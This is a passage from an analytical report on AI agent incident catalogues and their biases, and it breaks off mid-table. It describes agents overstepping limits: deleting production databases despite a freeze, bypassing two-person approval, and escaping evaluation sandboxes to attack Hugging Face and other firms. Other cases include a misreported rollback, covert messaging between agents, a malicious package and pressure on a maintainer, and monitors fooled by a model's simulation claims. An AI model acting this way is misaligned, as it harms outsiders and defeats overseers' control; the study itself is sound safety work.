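A catalogue's scope rule determines whether it includes a case like Drift. The Agent Incident Registry accepts cases in which an AI system was only the target if the exposure was specific to AI and involved a mechanism characteristic of agents, such as tool use, retrieval, delegated authority or an integration built for agents. PointGuard AI explicitly includes credential theft, supply-chain exposure and flaws in AI coding tools and frameworks. METR's list covers only agents that acted against their users' intentions, so it would exclude Drift and Lilli.

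The table applies three possible rules to the main cases.

| Case | Did the attacker mislead the model? | Did the agent's access shape the harm? | Did the event involve an agent product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | No | Yes, the agent sent its emails through the server | Yes |
| Amazon Q extension | No | No harm occurred, but the code was meant to use the agent | Yes |
| ClawHavoc skills | Unclear | Yes, if the agent ran the command | Yes |
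| Drift tokens | No | Only through the tokens that customers had granted | Yes |
| Lilli | No | No reported harm, though an attacker could have changed its prompts | Yes, if Lilli counts as an agent |

If a catalogue included only incidents in which the attacker misled the model, at most one of these five cases would qualify. Its attacks would be mostly prompt injections, and readers might conclude that agents fail in new ways and need mainly new defences. If it included any breach of an agent product, all five would qualify, or four if its compilers regard Lilli as a chatbot with a search function. Agents would then look much more like other business software. How specific to agents the pattern appears therefore depends partly on the inclusion rule.

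The middle question is probably the most useful one for a company that runs an agent, because it focuses on what the company can change, such as which components the agent loads, which tokens it holds, and who can edit its instructions. It also covers cases like Amazon Q, in which the attacker got in by a conventional route and intended to use the agent afterwards.

The same choice arises when somebody analyses only part of a catalogue. Kumar and colleagues base their main results on the 336 records in which a generative system acted, which excludes all 69 in which the AI was a target. This is sensible for studying what agents do, but a team that planned its defences from those 336 records alone could overlook thefts from the platform its agent runs on.

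Compilers can also put a conventional flaw under an agent-specific heading. IBM presents ClawJacked, a flaw in OpenClaw, as indirect prompt injection, but describes malicious websites breaking in by brute force, which normally means trying one password after another. A team that relied on the heading might filter what its agent reads, when limiting login attempts would help more.

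## Damage done without an attacker

An agent can do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. Kumar and colleagues recorded 92 failures without an adversary in the Agent Incident Registry, 87 of which harmed a real party. Those 87 are nearly half of the registry's 184 records of realised harm. Lists that concentrate on attacks mostly omit such failures, though METR's list of agents that acted against their users' intentions is an exception. Security tests that only feed an agent hostile input can't reveal these failures.

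The full catalogue also includes vehicles and other physical machines that run without generative AI, and these account for nearly half of the 92. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 38 are failures without an adversary, and 34 of those involved realised harm. Such failures make up 11% of the group's records but 42% of those with realised harm.

Harmless agent mistakes mostly stay out of the record, so the share of all mistakes that hurt somebody may be lower than nine in ten. Researchers routinely publish flaws that have harmed no one, but a company has little reason to announce that its agent nearly deleted a database.

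### The Replit deletion

The best-known case happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to a coding agent. A company founder had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. The agent could still access the live database and run commands without approval for each one. It ran several damaging commands and deleted the data.

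The founder, Jason Lemkin, learned of the deletion only afterwards. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's admission that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

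The agent reported the deletion accurately but was wrong about the recovery, which is a good reason to check such admissions against the logs. An admission also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the freeze.

### Cyera's 188 cases

The data-security company Cyera looked for more cases of this kind in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). The researchers started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and practitioners' online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean, filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 business-relevant cases of damage by agents, including 188 in which an autonomous system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

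The study doesn't make clear exactly what the 188 cases are. Elsewhere in it, 188 is the number of cases that involved companies' production systems, which is a different criterion. The study's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 and match neither total. Some incidents may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. They also describe three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. Because the amounts are identical, some of these may be the same story retold.

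The evidence for the examples is also uneven. Several each rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub. One user asked Claude Code to close a cryptocurrency position and reported that it also moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar, between two of the user's own accounts. In another example, a publicly accessible database exposed records from a Sears customer-service system, which can happen without an agent doing anything.

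Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series of posts that accompanied the launch of Agent Guardian, its product for this problem, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. The study is better evidence that other incidents like the Replit deletion have occurred than of how many there have been.

Deletions are the largest group, with 65 incidents, and Halamish and Tokarev attribute most of them to coding agents that worked without a confirmation step. In April 2026 a coding agent was working in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. After a problem with a credential, it sent the live infrastructure a command that deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy stored elsewhere, so PocketOS permanently lost some recent data.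 Lemkin got his data back, but a catalogue that records only whether harm occurred would code his case and PocketOS's the same way.

An agent can also harm people who have never used it. Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug, but it deleted part of a production environment to recreate it. Customers in mainland China lost a service they used to analyse their cloud costs for about 13 hours, and they had no way to stop an agent they didn't know about. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes.

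### Agents under test that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026 three organisations disclosed that agents had acted against outsiders during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had asked the agents to hack something, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag, and had switched off safeguards that block hacking in public products. But nobody had told the agents to target the real people and companies they reached. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

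| Evaluator | Extent | Outsiders affected | Boundary that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One connected series of intrusions by many agents | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | Isolation from the internet and between agents |
| Anthropic | Four incidents in seven runs | The target organisations, and systems that installed a malicious package | Isolation from the internet, which a misconfiguration had left open |
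| UK AISI | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Maintainers and users of open-source software | No enforced limit on what agents did online |

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet. They exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave each other messages, though they were supposed to work separately. By mid-July they had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one and obtained some private data. They had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

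The agents were looking for solutions to the evaluation's tasks, many of which may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a package service outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They repaired the service and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but didn't run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

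OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In July Anthropic reported three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. In September it added a fourth, which the first search had missed, and reported that a scan of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe. In all four, the model was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access and was never told which systems it was allowed to attack.

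In the first incident, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with a fictional target. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

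An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In the incident Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The UK AISI case is different because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

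AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. An agent went beyond the test in 10 of those runs, and AISI identified 19 separate actions within them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, and AISI declared one security incident.

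Unusually for an agent incident, the total number of runs is known. Mythos 5 exceeded the test's scope in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the task. The 21% therefore applies to this evaluation and is of little use for estimating how often Mythos 5 would exceed its scope elsewhere.

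### The conditions these cases share

In several of these cases, people relied on an instruction where they needed an enforced limit. Only the freeze instruction protected the Replit user's database. Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access did not prevent access once the connection turned out to work. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

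Instructions can make an agent less likely to attack without authorisation, but they don't guarantee that it won't. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on the same evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that how a company sets up an agent matters as well as the model. But some of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and continued anyway.

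The agents also had more authority than their tasks required. Kiro needed to fix a bug but had an engineer's permission to rebuild a production system. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment but could delete live data. AISI's agents needed a connection to download tools, but it also let them create accounts and write to strangers. Narrower permissions would have prevented the damage in each case, whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour.

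Mistakes in test systems damaged production systems because the two were connected. At Replit, Masad's remedy was to separate the test and production databases. In Anthropic's evaluations, the production systems belonged to other organisations, which did not know that a test was under way. OpenAI had separated its test machines from the internet but left them connected to a service that could reach it, so their isolation depended on how secure that service was.

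Finally, nothing paused the agent before a step that nobody could fully reverse. PocketOS had nine seconds to react, and the same command destroyed the backups it should have been able to restore from. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically, but it had already run on 15 systems. By contrast, the open-source project in the AISI case required a person to accept new code, and that check worked. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

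These conditions come from cases that went wrong. Many firms may give agents just as much access without any trouble, so the cases can't show how much each condition raises the risk. A firm with the same arrangement as one of these cases may still have enough reason to act, because the case can show which change would have stopped the failure.

### Security incidents or reliability failures

People disagree about whether failures like these belong in a record of security incidents. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* argues that security frameworks focus too much on attackers. Microsoft added seven failure modes to its list for agents in 2026, and Cyera reads all seven as assuming an attacker. The OWASP Agentic Top 10 has a category for "Rogue Agents" and cites the Replit deletion, but Cyera thinks such cases remain exceptions in a scheme built around attackers. This argument helps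 sell Cyera's product, but the NIS 2 definition also supports it, because under that definition the loss of data is an incident whoever caused it.

Another reason to count incidents without an attacker is that victims may have to contain an intrusion before they know who is responsible, as Hugging Face did when it found an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. If the definition of a security incident required a malicious person, Hugging Face would then have had to reclassify the breach, although the damage had not changed.

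The case for calling these incidents reliability failures is strongest for deletions. No intruder was involved at Replit or PocketOS, and the useful remedies are backups, separate environments and narrower permissions, which engineers also use against faulty scripts and human error. A security team that treated every such accident as an attack could waste time looking for an attacker. Bieringer and colleagues' narrower definition also keeps accidental deletions out of attack counts, where an increase could be mistaken for a rise in criminal activity.

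The evaluation cases are harder to describe as reliability failures, and Anthropic changed its assessment of its own cases. In July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", placing the fault mainly with the test setup. The models had been told they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. About a month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the cases to both operational security and the models' behaviour. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied only on the models' statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

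The change followed experiments in which Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop, which had seemed encouraging in July, may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. The revision is more credible because it goes against the company's interest.

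*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) also treats the model's conduct as a contributing cause, alongside the weaknesses of the test environment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. These were simulations, so the rates may not apply to real systems, but the results make it hard to blame the incident on a configuration error alone.

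A catalogue with several independent fields doesn't have to settle whether damage done without an attacker is a security failure or a reliability failure, but the answer matters to a team designing controls. Reliability engineering usually deals with components that fail by accident, whereas OpenAI's agents kept searching for a way around each restriction and shared what they found. An agent like that calls for the kind of containment that security teams design against intruders, even if nobody considers the agent an intruder.

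Reading the agent's stated reasons may not be enough to catch this behaviour either. Anthropic tested new monitors that review models' reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation and so treated its actions as harmless. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

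## Who reports, and what stays out of the record

An event enters a catalogue only if somebody notices it, somebody makes it public, and a compiler then finds and accepts it. The number of records of any one kind is therefore a product:

records = events × chance of detection × chance of disclosure × chance of cataloguing

Each chance applies only to events that passed the previous step. The chance of disclosure, for instance, is the share of detected events that become public.

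An invented example shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Suppose that in one year agents leak confidential data 1,000 times and delete live databases 50 times. Companies notice only 10% of the leaks, because nothing stops working, and 5% of those become public. They notice 80% of the deletions, and half of those become public. Suppose also that the catalogue includes every incident that becomes public.

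| | Leaks | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 50 |
| Detected | 100 | 40 |
| Disclosed and catalogued | 5 | 20 |

In this invented example, leaks are 20 times as common as deletions, but the catalogue contains four times as many deletions. A team that ranked the two dangers by number of records would get the order wrong. A real team couldn't correct the ranking by estimating the true totals, because nobody knows what percentage of each kind of incident reaches the catalogue. If a leak's overall chance of being recorded could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, five records could represent anywhere from 50 to 5,000 leaks.

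The three chances also tend to be high or low together. A severe event is easier to notice, harder to hide and more interesting to journalists. Wang and colleagues warn that their 695 incidents may over-represent severe outcomes and rarely include failures that organisations caught internally or never noticed. Research demonstrations are even more likely to be recorded, because the person who stages one knows exactly what happened and usually wants to publish it.

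### Events that nobody notices

People notice a deleted database when their software stops working, but an agent that leaks data usually keeps running as normal, and each step of the leak may be permitted. Wang and colleagues describe a financial services firm whose reconciliation agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request worded as routine administration. The export needed no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left. Software that looks for break-ins might have missed it, because the agent was using its own access for something that resembled its job.

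Missing logs can hide an attack even when somebody notices the damage. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the text used to manipulate an agent may exist only before or during the task and leave no trace. An investigator could then see that the agent had sent a file to a stranger but not why, and might reasonably conclude that it was a mistake. The event would be recorded, if at all, as a failure without an attacker. Logs can also be complete but hard to interpret. A web agent's log may record a click on a certain region of a page without showing that the region was an "approve" button.

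Sometimes only the party responsible for an intrusion can report it. The intrusions by Anthropic's test agents, for example, became known only when Anthropic searched its own transcripts. A criminal would have had no reason to tell the victims. Many companies that run agents probably don't keep the transcripts needed for such a search.

### What companies keep to themselves

A company that detects an incident may keep quiet about it because customers might leave or a detailed account could reveal trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where concern about exposing intellectual property has contributed to under-reporting. Two of the 44 cases in METR's list came from companies that shared them anonymously, so at least some firms will report incidents if they can stay anonymous.

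Vendors that host their own software can fix a flaw without telling anyone. When customers run the software themselves, the vendor has to tell them to update it, and a CVE number helps everyone identify the flaw. Microsoft did publish a CVE record for EchoLeak, although customers had nothing to install. Slack announced its patch on the day PromptArmor published the flaw, and the public might not have heard of it otherwise. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, give quiet fixes as one reason public reports may miss technical flaws.

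Many companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay researchers for reporting vulnerabilities privately, with terms that set out which findings qualify. Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI. They found no public reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. The other 120 accepted reports but didn't say how they would treat a problem with the AI. A company may still fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no mention of them in its policy but had patched one that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection.

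Where policies did mention AI flaws, they treated some kinds much more favourably than others:

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
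| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, but vendors evidently accepted flaws more readily when reports described the consequence, such as one customer reading another's data, than when they described how the model misbehaved. A vendor might therefore accept a finding written up as a data leak but reject the same finding written up as a prompt injection.

Vendors gave several reasons for their exclusions. Google explained in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that model security problems are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Meta excluded findings that researchers could not reproduce consistently. This rule suits agents poorly, because the same planted instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

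Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing. The study covers policies up to August 2025, and vendors were revising them quickly, so current terms may be more generous.

It is unclear whether a narrow bounty leads to fewer public records. A researcher who can't expect payment may look at another product, or find a flaw and never write it up. But a researcher whose report the vendor rejects may publish it, with no agreement to wait for a fix. PromptArmor published its Slack findings after Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient.

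The risk of legal action may also discourage publication. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses, which offer researchers some legal protection, in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws but only 18% of the rest.

### What the law makes companies report

Data breach laws require organisations to report some incidents, mostly those involving personal data. The breach that Spain's data protection authority announced in September 2026 became known because the company had notified the regulator. If the attacker's agent had taken only source code, the public might never have heard of it. According to Kumar and colleagues, the VERIS Community Database, an older public collection of breaches, carries a warning that legal requirements skew its sources. The agent catalogues that use regulators' records have the same bias.

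Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which the Act defines by the harm they cause. Providers must report an ordinary malfunction that causes a listed harm, but Article 73 doesn't require them to report an attacker taking control of a system if they regain control before anybody suffers such harm. Most coding agents and email assistants probably aren't high-risk systems, so the duty wouldn't cover them.

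The dates complicate matters further. Pustozerova and colleagues write that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus deferred the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems:

- For the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027.
- For the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

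The Act's logging rules are among the deferred requirements. Until they apply, a provider may have to report an incident even though it was not required to keep the logs needed to explain it, so Article 73 will probably add little to the record before then.

Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a code of practice sets out how. Providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model also report to the AI Office under Article 73, instead of to a national authority. Because these reports go to officials, a catalogue compiled from public sources will miss them unless somebody publishes them.

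### What compilers find

Compilers can't read everything that becomes public. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, and for some events elsewhere they relied on the AI Incident Database's English summaries. The registry doesn't record the language of a source or the country of an incident, so nobody can use it to measure how much the English-language search missed. An incident that only a Korean newspaper reported could easily be missing, so a Korean company that found few local cases in the registry couldn't conclude that it was safe.

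Press attention has a similar effect on general repositories. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on public material such as media reports and legal allegations, according to Paeth and colleagues. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 of its incidents that involved companies in their study. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% and misinformation 15%. They suspect that misinformation may be over-represented, because people who spread it want attention and its political importance attracts journalists. An attacker who steals data through an agent usually wants to avoid attention.

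Well-known products also attract more coverage. Wang and colleagues think their sources may over-represent consumer products and English-language journalism. A reporter has more reason to write about ChatGPT than about an insurer's internal claims agent, even if both make the same mistake. The insurer would then find few records of systems like its own, and could infer very little from that about how often such systems fail.

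A type of attack may also be rare in the record because defences against it work, and Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that worked. Recorded incidents usually lack the details of permissions and safeguards that a defender would want.

### How much depends on a few publishers

A single productive researcher can change a catalogue's overall results. Kumar and colleagues tested how much their results depended on particular publishers, using the 336 records in which a generative system acted. The largest source is the blog Embrace The Red, with 75 records, none of which involves realised harm.

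| Records included | With realised harm | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81 | 336 | 24% |
| Without Embrace The Red | 81 | 261 | 31% |
| Without the ten largest sources | 67 | 166 | 40% |

The ten largest sources supplied 170 records, just over half of the total, but only 14 of the 81 with realised harm. The remaining records come from many smaller sources, and a much larger share of them involve realised harm.

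None of the three percentages is the true one, because the share of records with realised harm depends on how many demonstrations people publish. The share would have risen if the blog's author had taken a year off and fallen if five more people had started similar blogs, even though agents would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

This dependence also makes the 24% less precise than it looks. A standard calculation, which treats the 336 records as independent, gives a range of 20–29%. Kumar and colleagues repeated the calculation by resampling whole publishers instead of single records, and the range widened to 15–38%. Even that may be too narrow, because one research project can appear on several websites. Both ranges reflect only uncertainty within the collection and do not account for incidents that never reached it.

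Vendors that publish a lot are also more visible in catalogues, as Anthropic is in METR's list. Kumar and colleagues warn that in their own registry, companies with mature disclosure programmes stand out. A buyer who compared vendors by number of records could penalise the most open one.

### Compilers with something to sell

Enkrypt AI, Cyera and PointGuard AI all sell products that protect agents, so they benefit if a long list of incidents persuades potential customers that agents are dangerous.

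Commercial interests also affect the material that compilers work from. Koi, Capsule Security, CodeWall and Unit 42 have an incentive to look for problems that their own or their parent company's products address. Even a catalogue run by a non-profit will contain many of their findings. Compilers therefore have reason to check these findings, but little reason to discard them. For example, a security company's researchers found EchoLeak, and Microsoft confirmed and fixed it.

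Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer's business is relevant to how they collected and coded the records. Their main safeguard, besides the quotation rule and the second person's review, is releasing the data and code behind every statistic. A reader who suspects that the registry exaggerates can look up the record and read its source. The researchers also plan a correction process independent of their employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data in September 2026. Until it is running, a company that disputes its entry may have to rely on a competitor to correct it.

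These safeguards work better against false or exaggerated records than against a skewed search, because a quotation can show that an incident was reported but not what the compilers would have found elsewhere.

Cyera's manual review and the Orca archive's separate count of confirmed damage probably improve those lists too. But released data that show how the compilers made each decision are more useful to a sceptical reader.

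### Warnings from software flaws and aviation

People who maintain older records met most of these problems long before there were AI agents. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, wrote as maintainers of two large databases of software vulnerabilities. They were tired of seeing journalists, vendors and academics draw conclusions that the databases could not support, such as rankings of which product was most secure. They named four kinds of bias, all of which also affect agent records:

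| Bias | What it affects | Example from agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which products and flaws researchers examine, and which sources a database monitors | The registry's compilers searched in English |
| Publication | How much of what people find becomes public | A vendor can repair a hosted service without announcing it |
| Abstraction | Whether related flaws get one identifier or several | The 335 malicious skills in the ClawHavoc campaign make one registry record |
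| Measurement | How accurately people analyse and rate a flaw | Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 |

Christey and Martin considered abstraction the most common source of problems, because analysts may mistake differences in record-keeping for differences in security. Measurement bias can be just as misleading. When a report is vague, analysts often score the flaw for the worst possible impact, so the least understood flaws can look the most serious.

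They also described how one person can change the totals. In August 2008, a researcher with a simple but effective method for finding symlink flaws, in which a program follows a misleading shortcut to the wrong file, caused a large spike in reports of them. The opposite happened with industrial control systems when a prominent researcher who had published many flaws in them began keeping new ones private, because they gave the researcher's new business an advantage over competitors. Christey and Martin expected articles about the changing number of these flaws to leave out the reason.

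Aviation has a much larger record of a different kind. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with funding from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports in 2023 alone, hundreds of times the size of the agent registry. But the FAA advises that the information "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends".

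The reasons closely match the filters on agent incidents. Some people don't know that the system exists, some groups are more motivated to report than others, and people may not bother to report an event that seems minor. Compilers then enter fewer than 20% of submitted reports in the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and the FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data.

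A new way of reporting can also change the numbers. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes how the share of annual reports that came from air traffic controllers rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011. The rise apparently came from a new reporting programme for controllers, so it is weak evidence that they were making more mistakes. A legal duty to report agent incidents could have the same effect.

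The aviation system attracts reports partly by protecting the people who file them. Someone who breaks a rule by accident can, under certain conditions, avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days. This probably brings in many events that would otherwise go unreported, but it also gives people who have broken a rule a stronger reason to report than people who only saw a hazard. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that a similar approach could support the AI Act's reporting duty. They point to the EU's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, avoid punishing people who report and require identifying details to be removed.

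The FAA warns against using the reports to measure frequency but considers them potentially "very effective for identifying hazards". When a report describes a dangerous situation, NASA alerts the responsible organisation. In 2023 it sent an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the required standards but that the markings could be hard to identify in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway's edge, which it could do without knowing how often pilots had been confused.

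## What counts can say about trends and comparisons

The Agent Incident Registry shows why a single percentage can mislead. Kumar and colleagues report how many of its records involve realised harm for each disclosure route:

| Disclosure route | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack seen in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Vulnerability report | 199 | 2 | 1% |
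| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Harm is recorded in 179 of the 202 records of attacks and failures (89%), but in only 5 of the 285 records of reports and demonstrations (2%). No route has a share near the overall 38%, which depends on how many records of each kind the registry contains. The overall share would fall to 24% if researchers had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations with the same rate of harm, and would rise to 89% if the registry accepted no such records.

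The routes themselves explain much of the pattern. Researchers usually report a flaw before it has harmed anyone, and companies seldom announce a failure that harmed no one. Most failed attacks probably go unreported too, so 84% is not the success rate of attacks on agents. To estimate the risk of using an agent, a firm would need to know how many agents or agent runs were exposed to the danger, which the registry does not record.

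### Whether more autonomous agents do more harm

Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, compared with 24% for semi-autonomous systems and only 8% for both assistants and approval-gated copilots. A reader might conclude that full autonomy makes harm more than six times as likely. But the four groups also differ in how their incidents became public, as the number of harmful records in each cell shows:

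| Disclosure route | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack seen in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Vulnerability report | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

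Attacks and failures make up 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated copilots, 31% for semi-autonomous systems and 56% for fully autonomous ones. These percentages are close to the harm shares. Assistants are in the registry mainly because researchers tested them.

One way to remove this difference is to give every group the same mix of routes. In the full catalogue, attacks make up 22.6% of records, failures 18.9%, vulnerability reports 40.9% and demonstrations 17.7%. Applying those weights to the harm shares for assistants gives:

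(2/3 × 22.6%) + (4/4 × 18.9%) + (1/57 × 40.9%) + (0/19 × 17.7%) ≈ 35%

The table compares the results for all four groups. The middle row is calculated from the cells above it and doesn't appear in Kumar and colleagues' paper. The last row is their calculation, which uses the same weights but covers all 487 records, including records involving physical machines and cases in which the agent was only a target.

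| Share with realised harm | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded, 336 records | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Reweighted, 336 records (new calculation) | 35% | 41% | 33% | 43% |
| Reweighted, 487 records (Kumar and colleagues) | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

Most of the gap disappears in both versions, and approval-gated copilots now look worse than semi-autonomous systems. The copilot result is almost worthless because it depends on one attack and one failure. If the attack had done no harm, the copilots' 41% would have been 19%. The figure for assistants depends on only seven attacks and failures. Kumar and colleagues consider the approval-gated cells too small to support a precise adjustment.

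The reweighted percentages depend on the mix of routes used to weight them, so they aren't risks either. They would be 23%, 28%, 22% and 32% with the mix found in the 336 records instead of that in the full catalogue.

The calculation also doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. If agents working alone do cause more accidents, those accidents would enter the registry as failures without an attacker. The extra danger would then appear as a different mix of routes, which is what reweighting removes. The adjusted comparison may therefore hide the effect of autonomy, though the original may greatly exaggerate it. Deciding between them would require the number of runs at each level of autonomy.

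Software flaws have a partial denominator, because anyone can count those with a CVE number. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard on the exploitation of flaws, uses that count to test whether severity ratings predict attacks. Within 90 days of publication, attackers had exploited 2.7% of flaws rated critical and 0.92% of those rated high. Yet 61% of exploited flaws were rated below critical, because there are so many more of those. Someone who saw only the list of exploited flaws might wrongly conclude that the ratings don't predict attacks.

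### Three dates for every incident

Trends are also hard to judge from counts, because an incident happens, becomes public and enters a catalogue on different dates. Aim Labs found EchoLeak in January 2025 and Microsoft disclosed it that June. A catalogue launched in September 2026 could only have added it more than a year after the disclosure.

The choice of date can reverse a trend. In an invented example, agents come into use at the start of a year and cause exactly 100 incidents every quarter. Of each 100, 40 become public in the same quarter, 30 in the next, 20 in the one after and 10 in the one after that. At the end of the year, a compiler who knows of every public incident would have these figures:

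| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
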